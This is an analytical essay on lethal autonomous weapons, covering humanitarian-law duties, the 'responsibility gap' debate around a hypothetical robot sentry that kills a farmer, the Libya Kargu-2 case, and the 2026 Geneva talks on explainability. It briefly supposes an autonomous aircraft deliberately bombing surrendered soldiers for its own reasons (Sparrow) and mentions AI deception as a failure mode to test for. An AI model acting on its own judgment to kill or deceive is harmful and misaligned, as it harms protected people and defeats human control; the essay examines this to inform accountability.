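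Nasu and the ICRC both think an army may be denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors) if it sends a machine against people while knowing that the machine cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds. Even governments find surrender hard to define. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

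At an ammunition depot, even a perfect reading of the camera image might not establish whether a person is a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who is helping the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. A thermal image doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two, so interpretability research wouldn't help.

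### What the officer has to decide at dusk

The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it engages a person or object, and that each of these attacks begins when someone switches the weapon on. An officer who activates a robot sentry at dusk would therefore have to assess at that moment everyone it might shoot before dawn. The ICRC wants the officer to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, allowing for changes the officer could reasonably foresee.

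No guard could meet this demand if it were taken literally, because every guard makes mistakes. The duty of precautions is more realistic because it requires only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. In the earlier example, only one in three of the people the sentry flagged was armed, so an officer who knew that figure could hardly claim that a flag removed the doubt.

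The committee argues that an army can't excuse a missing precaution by saying that its robot acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If soldiers could have used a weapon that allows a warning or a human check, the rules may oblige them to use it. An automatic shutdown or similar safety feature does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

There is usually time for a warning and a human check when raiders approach on foot, so an officer who lets the robot sentry fire on its own may be breaking the law even if engineers can explain every shot.

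The comparison could also favour the robot. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said in 2013 that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them (reprinted in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). But an army could invoke that obligation only if it had good evidence that its robot complied better than people in the place where it was used.

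### What a legal reviewer has to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Turkey have not joined. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol must carry out formal reviews, but the ban on indiscriminate weapons binds those states too.

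A reviewer has to know what the weapon will do in its normal or expected use, so the ICRC infers that the weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable to the reviewer. It also says the state must review the weapon again after any change that affects how it selects or engages targets. Each new set of weights for the sentry's network would therefore need a review. A robot that kept learning in the field would need one almost continually, which is a good practical reason to fix the weights before it leaves the factory.

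Reviewers can approve a weapon on conditions, which commanders then receive as instructions. A reviewer might allow the sentry only at sealed sites, or forbid its use within a kilometre of farmland. Kwik and van Engers think setting such conditions is much more useful than expecting an officer to interpret a network in the field.

In an essay for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby leaves open whether good test results can replace an explanation. If reviewers could approve only weapons that deserve complete trust, states could buy very few. Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree, and he thinks national policy will then have to set the level each type of system needs, based on its task and the consequences of failure. On a scale from zero to ten, a system involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and most systems involved in using force would need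 a high score.

Nobody yet knows how to assign that score. Boothby says that testers must list every factor that can make a system go wrong, from manufacturing faults and hacking to deception by the AI, and test for all of them. With a learned controller, they cannot show that the list is complete. Boothby also expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue a useful weapon vigorously, even if some readings of the law would forbid it.

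Humans make mistakes too, but Boothby thinks people can identify, understand and learn from them. This seems slightly too generous, since soldiers are often wrong about why they fired. Still, an army usually has some idea of what to change after a soldier's mistake.

Reviews offer civilians only limited protection, because each government examines its own weapons and most publish little or nothing about the results.

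### How nobody could be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by describing what the machine will do. The operator answers for what the machine does as described, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
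3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody else has enough control over it either.
5. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

People who burn down their house with a candle are normally responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

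The third premise fits the sentry only partly. If engineers freeze its weights after training, the army can test the exact controller it will use. Matthias objects to relying on statistics because knowing how often a machine works well does not guarantee that it won't make an error. But gun manuals don't guarantee where each bullet will land either, and people still hold gunners responsible.

Matthias also assumed that society needs learning machines, because simpler ones can't run the lifts in a huge office tower or diagnose cancer where there is no specialist. This assumption is less convincing for an armed sentry robot, since an army can post a human guard instead.

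Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar gap to argue that it would be wrong to use such weapons at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take a lot of resources. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

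Sparrow then rules out each candidate. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. If the aircraft makes choices they could not predict, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not control the choice either. The machine can't be responsible, because responsibility involves the possibility of punishment, and nothing people did to it would make it suffer in a morally serious way. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to answer for what they do.

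Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. Sparrow admits that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict it, using it is much like firing long-range artillery, where the commander remains responsible for shells that miss. The argument applies only to machines with something like beliefs and aims of their own. The sentry is opaque, but nothing suggests that it has these, so by Sparrow's own reasoning the officer at the depot could be responsible for the farmer's death.

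Opacity weakens the artillery comparison in a different way, because a gunner knows roughly how large the risk is, while the officer may not. In the sentry's case, any gap in responsibility would come from what the officer doesn't know, not from the machine having a will of its own.

### Answering for the risk

Even an officer who can't control whom the robot shoots decides whether to deploy it, where and for how long. The officer therefore controls the risk of a wrongful death and can be to blame for taking it. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that, in almost all cases, some human is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows from it. Seumas Miller, writing for the Hague think tank HCSS (2025), agrees that unpredictability creates no gap in moral responsibility, even if it creates one in legal responsibility.

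This reply works well when the officer knows the risk, and it also works when the officer knows that nobody has measured it. An officer who is told that the sentry has never been tested in fog, and switches it on in fog anyway, has very little excuse, because knowing that a risk is unmeasured is itself a reason for caution.

The reply is weaker if the army gave the officer a false figure. The people who produced or approved the figure should then answer for it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide responsibility this way. Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, adds in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that errors in war are likely to come from linked mistakes by people and machines. Looking only for a human error or only for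 a machine error can therefore miss the cause.

If responsibility is divided among twenty people who each contributed a little, each can say that someone else made the decisive mistake, and perhaps none of them knew enough to prevent the death. The tracing condition for meaningful human control would rule out this arrangement, because it requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts that they may have to answer for it.

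An army could also decide in advance who will be responsible. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the robots do. One objection is that this only appoints a scapegoat, since signing a document gives nobody control over a neural network. But a general who had to sign would have a strong motive to ask first whether the robots can operate in fog, tell farm tools from weapons and recognize surrender. Prompting those questions is probably more valuable than being able to punish the general afterward.

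States remain liable whether or not any individual is held responsible. The officer is part of the state's armed forces, and Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its forces do. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about software weapons, arguing that autonomy complicates individual responsibility but not the attribution of an attack to a state.

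However, a state normally owes compensation only if it broke the law. If the officer took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say that the strike that killed the farmer did not break the law. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* discusses, would make states liable for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual has committed a crime. But Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* warns that even a successful case might neither deter future harm nor give victims retributive justice.

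### Why crimes are hard to prove

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes it as undisputed that humans must retain responsibility because machines can't be held to account. It adds that the policy debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice. For serious crimes, the practical obstacle is the defendant's state of mind.

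The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A defendant must have meant to cause the result or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians, but a reckless person must still be aware of a risk and take it anyway. An officer who had no idea that the sentry mistook hoes for rifles meets neither standard.

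A fraud case from finance shows why prosecutors need evidence of intent. The American trader Michael Coscia used high-speed programs to place false orders that misled other traders. The court convicted him largely because of testimony that the programs had been ordered for this purpose. Kwik and van Engers report that the lawyer Yavar Bathaee doubts prosecutors could have won without that evidence. If someone had instructed a learning program only to maximise profit, and its training had produced the same tactic, nobody would have intended the fraud.

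Statistics complicate the officer's defence. Suppose the manual says that the sentry wrongly fires at one unarmed person in 1,000, and that 50 unarmed people come near the fence each night. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shooting in $n$ nights is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50n}.$$

This probability is about 5% for one night, 78% for thirty nights and 99% for a hundred. The officer could not have known that the robot would shoot this farmer, but did know that it would almost certainly shoot somebody like him if it stayed at the fence all season. A prosecutor would emphasise the risk over the whole season, while a defence lawyer would emphasise how small it was on that night. The defence would add that the officer was trying to stop raiders and never directed an attack at civilians, just as a pilot who knows that some bombs miss does not aim at the houses they hit.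 That argument would probably defeat a charge of deliberately attacking civilians, but it would be a weak defence against a charge of neglecting precautions.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to armed robots. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander can be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable steps. But the doctrine dates from a time when subordinates were people, as Oimann notes in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot without intent can't commit one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm, so there may be nothing the commander should have noticed.

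*Warfare* (2026) finds the argument for a responsibility gap most persuasive in cases like these, when a machine does something unpredictable and blaming the person who made the original decision seems unfair. But it could also be unfair to exempt people from prosecution because they don't know how a weapon behaves, and doing so would give them a reason not to find out. Kwik and van Engers warn that opacity could protect users and designers in this way.

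A government could reduce that incentive by creating a simpler offence of using an autonomous weapon outside the conditions that its legal review approved. Prosecutors would need to prove only where and when the officer switched on the robot and that the officer had received the instructions, so they would not have to explain the network.

### Did a machine choose the target?

Before investigators can ask why a machine chose a target, they have to establish that it did. The fighting in Libya in 2020 shows how hard this can be. In March that year, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The government forces had howitzers, rocket launchers, armed drones and small Turkish quadcopters called Kargu-2, which dive at a target and explode.

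A UN Panel of Experts described the offensive in a March 2021 report. Rešlová reprints the disputed passage, which says that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It adds that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

The passage does not establish that robots killed people on their own, although news outlets announced that this might have happened for the first time. Because the passage uses the word "or", it is unclear which weapon hit whom. Even a drone that can attack without a data link may have had one that day, with an operator watching. The panel recorded heavy losses among Haftar's forces, but did not say how many people the Kargu-2 killed, if any.

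Experts interpreted the report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning software was in use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said that outsiders did not know whether it had. The manufacturer said in a sales brochure that its software could attack vehicles and people, but that doesn't establish which mode a user selected in Libya.

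The wreckage would not have settled the matter either, because the drone carries a camera and a processor in both autonomous and manual modes. In Kallenborn's words, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The best evidence would be the operator's control station and the mission file, and the side that used the weapon normally keeps both. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia had better evidence because they recovered a module with readable code.

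Nasu considers the debate about whether a robot killed someone in Libya misguided, because what matters is whether the weapon could comply with the law and whether people used it lawfully. This is sensible for judging the legality of the attack, but individual responsibility depends partly on who or what chose the target. If an operator steered the drone, investigators can look for a person who saw the victim on a screen and decided to attack. If software chose the target, they have to find out who launched the drone and what that person knew about it.

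### The farmer at the fence

One night the sentry kills a farmer who came through the gap in the fence with a hoe. Unlike a Kargu-2, the sentry is not destroyed by its own attack, so investigators can examine it. They first need its command log, which should show who switched it on, what zone and hours they set, whether it needed approval to fire, and whether the supervisor tried to stop it. They also need the images and the exact software version to replay the shot, and the radio and sensor records, which might reveal enemy interference.

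The paperwork matters just as much. Investigators should collect the trial results, the legal review and its conditions, the manual, reports of earlier mistakes, and the history of software updates. A replay with the hoe edited out might show that the hoe triggered the shot. That explanation becomes legally useful when investigators can connect it to something somebody knew.

If the manual warned about farm tools and the officer put the robot next to a field anyway, the officer is the obvious person to blame and could face a charge based on recklessness. If the testers knew but the warning never reached the manual, responsibility lies with whoever withheld it. If the supplier installed new weights and nobody reviewed them, investigators should look at the people who released the update. The army also has a duty to prevent another such strike, so it would have to correct or withdraw every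 robot with the same software.

Without an explanation, the causal link is uncertain too. Someone who fires a missile on a windy day still causes the damage if the wind blows it into a block of flats, because a reasonable person would have considered the wind. Kwik and van Engers doubt that courts would treat a user the same way if nobody could say what had triggered the machine. An enemy could also be part of the cause without knowing it. If raiders had started carrying their rifles like hoes to get past the sentry, and engineers had retrained it to shoot them, the raiders would have contributed to the farmer's death.

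The views about responsibility differ most when everyone followed the procedures, the trials were thorough, and nobody had found the weakness.

| View | Who answers for the farmer's death | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap (Matthias) | Nobody | No one could have predicted the shot |
| Argument against use (Sparrow) | Nobody, if the robot really chose for itself, so the army should not have used it | Otherwise the officer answers, as with artillery |
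| Responsibility for risk | The officer, for taking the risk | The officer knew that the robot sometimes shoots unarmed people |
| Shared responsibility | Everyone who helped to approve and use the robot | Each answers for their own decisions |
| Responsibility assigned in advance | The senior person who signed | That person agreed to answer for every outcome |
| State liability | The state | The attack broke the law, or the state accepts liability without fault |

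The fifth premise is well supported where it concerns foresight. Before dusk, the officer must have good grounds to expect the robot to act lawfully, and at this depot an opaque controller makes such grounds hard to obtain. Holding someone responsible afterwards is easier than Matthias and Sparrow feared, because people knowingly accept most of the risk, though it is hardest in a criminal court.

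For the remaining cases, liability without fault seems the best solution. The farmer's family would not have to prove what anyone intended or what the network responded to, which matters because the army holds nearly all the evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can internally gather all the evidence it needs to establish responsibility without disclosing any of it at home. The family would receive compensation, but nobody could tell them why the robot had fired if the engineers could not interpret the network.

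## The Geneva talks on explainability

A treaty could state how well people must understand a weapon before they let it choose its own targets, which the law of armed conflict leaves unclear. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In July 2026 their draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The word "explainable" was removed from the draft on 3 September, a day before the states adopted their report.

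### The consensus rule

In 2016 the members of the CCW set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems. In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the kind of instrument, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The elements could end up in a binding protocol or a political declaration, or they could go unused.

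Consensus means that a text passes only if none of the CCW's 128 members objects. If 127 governments want the word "explainable" and one refuses it, the chair has to delete the word, find a substitute or give up the report. In principle, a government that wants the word can also block a report that lacks it. But governments that want new rules lose more when the talks fail than governments content with existing law, so their threats to block are less credible. An advantage of consensus is that any text that passes has at least the acquiescence of Russia, the United States, China, Israel, India, Türkiye and Ukraine, which all take part.

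ThePrint reported in March 2026 that governments including Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said others want new rules to close gaps in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

Although the elements are not binding, delegates spent hours arguing over "must" and "should" because later negotiators will probably start from whatever wording exists. Ireland's delegate made this point on 2 September, saying that the important thing was to mention the four terms so that successors could carry them forward. The source is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record and contains obvious errors. It is a better guide to what delegates argued than to their exact words.

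### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Campaigners and some governments, including Mexico's, still speak of "meaningful human control", the phrase that Article 36 introduced in 2013, but the drafts use other words. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows for the fact that a ship's gun on the open sea needs less supervision than a robot in a village, but it also leaves each government to decide what its own context requires. Delegations were already disputing what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

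In the final week, the draft's wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The word "human" can cover both nouns in the old wording but covers only "judgment" in the new one, so a government could argue that a limit in the software counts as control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text also made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

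The draft of 3 September made another change that may matter more in practice, adding "as feasible" to the paragraph on how people exercise judgement. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, since an army in a fast battle could say that supervision was not feasible. "Feasible" is a familiar standard in the duty of precautions, so it has some legal meaning. But an army that chose a robot for its speed would itself have made supervision unfeasible.

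"Meaningful" at least implied that some control is too weak to count. "Control and human judgment" includes no standard, so the strength of the demand depends on the measures listed after it, such as training for users, the four terms, and limits on targets, area and duration. The four terms were among the few parts of the draft that indicated what people should be able to know about the weapon.

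### The four terms in successive drafts

The December 2025 text omitted the four terms. Earlier versions must have contained them, because France and Stop Killer Robots both welcomed their return in 2026. The draft report of 7 July had them in paragraph 39(c). In its August working paper, the ICRC discussed that paragraph together with the prohibition in paragraph 32 on using weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit. The numbering shifted after In den Bosch suggested changes, so delegates discussed the provision as 40(c) on 2 September, but it was 39(c) again the next day.

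| Version | Which of the four terms it contained | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | None | |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | All four | The terms return, with an "adequate" standard |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | All four | "Adequate" goes, and the weapon's effects must be predictable as well as its operation |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Reliable, predictable, traceable | "Explainable" goes, and "adequately" returns, but only before "reliable" |

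The drafts debated in 2026 used the verb "should", so even the July draft would only have recommended that an army be able to explain its weapons. Norway and Ireland pointed this out when other delegations complained about new obligations.

The robot sentry at the depot illustrates the difference between the July and September versions. Under both, its army should keep the logs and software versions needed to reconstruct a shot, and should know how the robot will treat people who come to the fence. Under the July version, the army should also be able to account for the shot in terms that somebody can understand. If the robot killed the farmer, an army that followed the September version could replay the shot perfectly and stop there. It would have no separate reason to edit the hoe out of the image and check whether the robot would still fire.

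### What governments wanted on 2 September

Governments finished setting out a long list of positions in the afternoon session, which is recorded in a second United Nations transcript. Many did not object to the terms as drafted, but most of the large military powers did.

| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium, Austria, Mexico, Spain, Chile | Keep all four terms |
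| France, Australia, Singapore, Japan | Add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" |
| Türkiye | Restore "adequately" before "predictable" and "reliable" |
| United Kingdom | Add "sufficiently" before "predictable", keep "explainable" and preferably drop "traceable" |
| India | Rework "predictable" and "reliable", with reservations about the other two |
| United Arab Emirates | An appropriate level of predictability and reliability, with no absolute technical requirements |
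| Israel | "Sufficiently predictable and reliable" functions, without the other two terms |
| China | Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" |
| United States | Replace the provision with testing for reliability |
| Russia | Clarify what the terms mean before agreeing to them |

China's proposal would have deleted three of the four terms, leaving only "reliable". China argued that the text should respect national circumstances and avoid interfering in domestic affairs. But manufacturers could have met a requirement for reliability alone with a good average score.

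### Pakistan's case for the four terms

Pakistan gave the most complete defence of the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Another paragraph of the draft asked people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would comply with the law. To do so, they must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, which requires predictability, and it must behave that way consistently, which requires reliability. Further paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigations. Pakistan argued that neither is possible after an attack without traceability and explainability. The four terms therefore connect human control before an attack to accountability after it, which is why the ICRC called them bridging concepts. Brazil also divided them into two that apply before an attack and two that apply after it.

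This is the best argument anyone made that week, and it is convincing about predictability, reliability and traceability. An officer cannot weigh civilian harm without some idea of what the robot will do, and investigators cannot get far without logs. The argument is weaker for explainability. Investigators can hold an officer responsible for taking a known risk even if the investigators do not know what the network responded to. They need an explanation mainly when everyone followed the instructions, or when they must decide whether the same fault threatens other people.

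Italy gave a different reason to keep explainability. Understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps developers find unintended bias, such as a learned association between raiders and one kind of clothing, which testers might not otherwise think to look for.

Bangladesh worried that if autonomous weapons separate people from the consequences of their decisions, investigators will find it harder to attribute violations, and the law will deter fewer of them. It wanted an assurance that autonomy would not shield someone who was otherwise guilty, but it did not want automatic liability for commanders or programmers. This supports good records more directly than it supports explainable networks, since investigators mainly need to know what the people involved knew and decided.

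### Do the terms lack agreed meanings?

Russia said it did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, and offered to help define them. The UAE considered predictability and reliability very important but pointed out that several of the terms have no agreed technical or legal definition. It preferred to ask whether the people in charge understand the system well enough to make informed decisions. India had similar difficulty with "explainable" and "traceable", which do not come from IHL, and could not foresee how they would affect weapon design.

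Russia's objection is fair, because engineers and officials do use these words inconsistently, but the problem can be fixed. On 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions, which are recorded in a third United Nations transcript. The definitions of traceability, reliability and predictability are close to the usual technical meanings and clear enough for a state to apply. The speaker defined explainability as understanding the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Russia's objection is strongest against this definition, because it leaves open who has to understand them and how deeply.

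Norway replied that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept, and that the elements were only a starting point for later work. The law of armed conflict already relies on words without exact definitions, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality, so a missing definition is a poor reason to leave the idea out instead of defining it.

Definitions would probably not have satisfied Russia anyway. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference a week later, its delegate said Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions on such weapons and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Russia's view that these weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of force.

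### Does the law require anyone to understand a weapon?

The United States objected to both the paragraph's introduction and the four terms. It argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon system, and that any requirement should refer to the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It proposed instead asking states to test their weapons, as appropriate, so that people could understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use them in compliance with those rules.

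This is correct as a description of the treaties. It is also a larger concession than it seems, because the American wording still requires something close to the functional knowledge that many supporters of the four terms want. The American proposal mentioned testing and reliability but included nothing for investigators, such as records or explanations of individual attacks.

Switzerland asked how a state could comply with international humanitarian law if it couldn't predict the effects of the weapons it wanted to use. Utrecht University, in a statement shared with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that although the treaties don't list predictability as a separate requirement, the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality presume that attackers can foresee effects.

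Israel wanted to remove "anticipated" from paragraph 32, arguing that the law requires only reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm and that unexpected things often happen in battle. They do, but Israel confused an unexpected result with having no basis for an expectation.

The ICRC and Ireland also rejected the assumption that a new text should only repeat existing law. The CCW's amended protocol on mines restates general rules and then adds technical requirements. For example, no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The United States and Russia have both joined that protocol, so they have accepted engineering standards that general IHL does not contain. This is a good precedent, but a comparable limit would be harder to set for a learned controller, because a robot's error rate varies much more between an empty border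 and a field at harvest than a mine's failure rate does from one place to another.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. The August wording, read literally, could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. France similarly argued that full explainability may not always be possible or necessary when a weapon uses machine learning.

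Both claims are true, but no government was asking for perfection. Pakistan said so on 3 September, and Norway thought that a normal reading of the text would not demand certainty. Adding a qualifier was therefore an easy concession, which Norway was willing to make. But the qualifiers that Türkiye suggested set different standards. "Sufficiently" measures a weapon against what its users need to know, while "to the extent feasible" measures it against what engineers can achieve. If nobody can work out how the sentry behaves in fog, its army has done everything feasible and the robot passes the second standard, although no officer could responsibly switch it on in those conditions. The feasibility standard becomes more lenient as the network becomes more opaque, which defeats the purpose of the provision.

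Australia's version avoids this problem because it states what predictability and explainability are for. Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with international humanitarian law. Singapore supported "adequately" or "sufficiently" because delegations kept asking what level of predictability and reliability the text required.

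Neither word answers that question by itself. In den Bosch had removed "adequate" in August because it was ambiguous, and a government that judges its own weapons can find almost anything adequate. A later text would need to specify how states should test for adequacy and, ideally, who checks the result.

When the group discussed testing, In den Bosch wanted it to take place in simulations so that states would not use a battlefield as a testing ground, but his August version dropped the word "realistic" from the paragraph. Ireland, Mexico, Ukraine and Australia stressed that simulations should be realistic, and the ICRC suggested that they represent the expected operational environment as far as feasible. The dispute mattered because "predictable" loses most of its meaning if a state can cite success in a clean simulated field as evidence of how a robot will behave in a muddy one at harvest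 time.

### Explainable to whom, and for what?

The United Kingdom wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. This is a sensible improvement because it specifies who needs the explanation and does not require soldiers to understand the network's calculations.

The British view of "traceable" is less convincing. The delegate correctly explained that the technical term does not refer to tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. The United Kingdom considered the technical sense close to explainability and suggested that the text use that word instead, although it did not object to keeping "traceable" if the text tied it to explainability. But the two are different, since a state can keep good logs of a network that nobody can interpret. British decision-makers might manage with explanations alone,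 but investigators would want the logs even more.

The revised draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", the opposite of what the United Kingdom had suggested. Governments that doubted whether engineers could explain a neural network at all probably found traceability easier to accept, because a state can achieve most of it with ordinary record-keeping.

Utrecht University suggested a way to keep the substance of the provision even if the provision itself failed. Paragraph 32's prohibition already covered predictability. The paragraphs on testing and bias covered reliability, and those on human understanding of the weapon's capabilities and effects covered explainability. Traceability was covered least, so Utrecht proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned.

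This was the most practical drafting idea of the day, because a rule to keep logs is easier to apply than a rule to be "traceable", and an inspector could check it. But states also objected to the paragraphs meant to hold the other ideas. The United States considered paragraph 32 unclear and a duplicate of existing prohibitions. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigating incidents, and later to change its "must" to "are encouraged to". Spreading the four ideas through the text would have kept a single deletion from removing them all, but several deletions could still have done so.

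### The last two days

The revised draft of 3 September called for weapons to be adequately reliable, predictable and traceable. It also dropped an earlier paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that users could not employ lawfully. France, South Korea and others had wanted that paragraph to allow research and countermeasures, while Türkiye, Israel and Russia had wanted it deleted.

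Chile was concerned that explainability no longer appeared with the other three terms, but was ready to accept the report. Pakistan, Austria and Peru also regretted the removal, and Peru added that it would favour bringing "explainable" back if others wanted further deletions from the provision. Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for the removal. None of the four governments threatened to block the report over the word. The consensus rule tends to work in this way against those who want a report to include more.

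The United States still preferred to delete the whole provision but offered to work on the concepts if the others accepted that this would take much more time. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable". Türkiye noticed that "adequately" no longer applied to "predictable" and asked for a qualifier there. In den Bosch set the provision aside for further work because there were many more requests to speak and a solution did not seem close.

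On the evening of 4 September the group suspended its formal meeting, stopped the clock so that it would not run out of time, and returned to a smaller room to finish bargaining behind closed doors. It adopted the report by consensus that day. The next morning, before the text was public, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

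When in den Bosch presented the report to the preparatory meeting, his summary did not mention any of the four terms. He said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This preserves part of what supporters wanted from explainability, since an officer who does not know how the robot behaves in fog does not understand its effects there. But it does not require anyone to understand why the robot fired a particular shot. The summary does not show whether "predictable" and "traceable" remained in the text after the last night, and nothing in it suggests that "explainable" was restored.

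In den Bosch also recorded how the group understood paragraph 25, which describes the weapons that the elements cover. According to a United Nations transcript from the hours before adoption, the description depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. A loitering munition that can switch between manual and autonomous modes would therefore seem to be covered even if its maker advertises the manual one. The transcript also shows that the paragraph treats a "specific group of targets", such as an enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves, differently from a category within which the machine chooses the targets. "Armed intruders" is a category, so the sentry would be covered.

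At the same session, Türkiye said that the elements create no new legal obligations, should not become the basis of a binding treaty, and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that they do not require anyone to share source code or training data. This last reservation matters for opacity because outside experts who can't examine a system have to rely on its owner's explanation.

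Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations, and blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations, and thought another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve the remaining disputes.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was ready for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, 66 of them CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

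There were two proposals for the next step. A group of seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The word "protocol" was important in both because a CCW protocol is a treaty that binds the states that join it.

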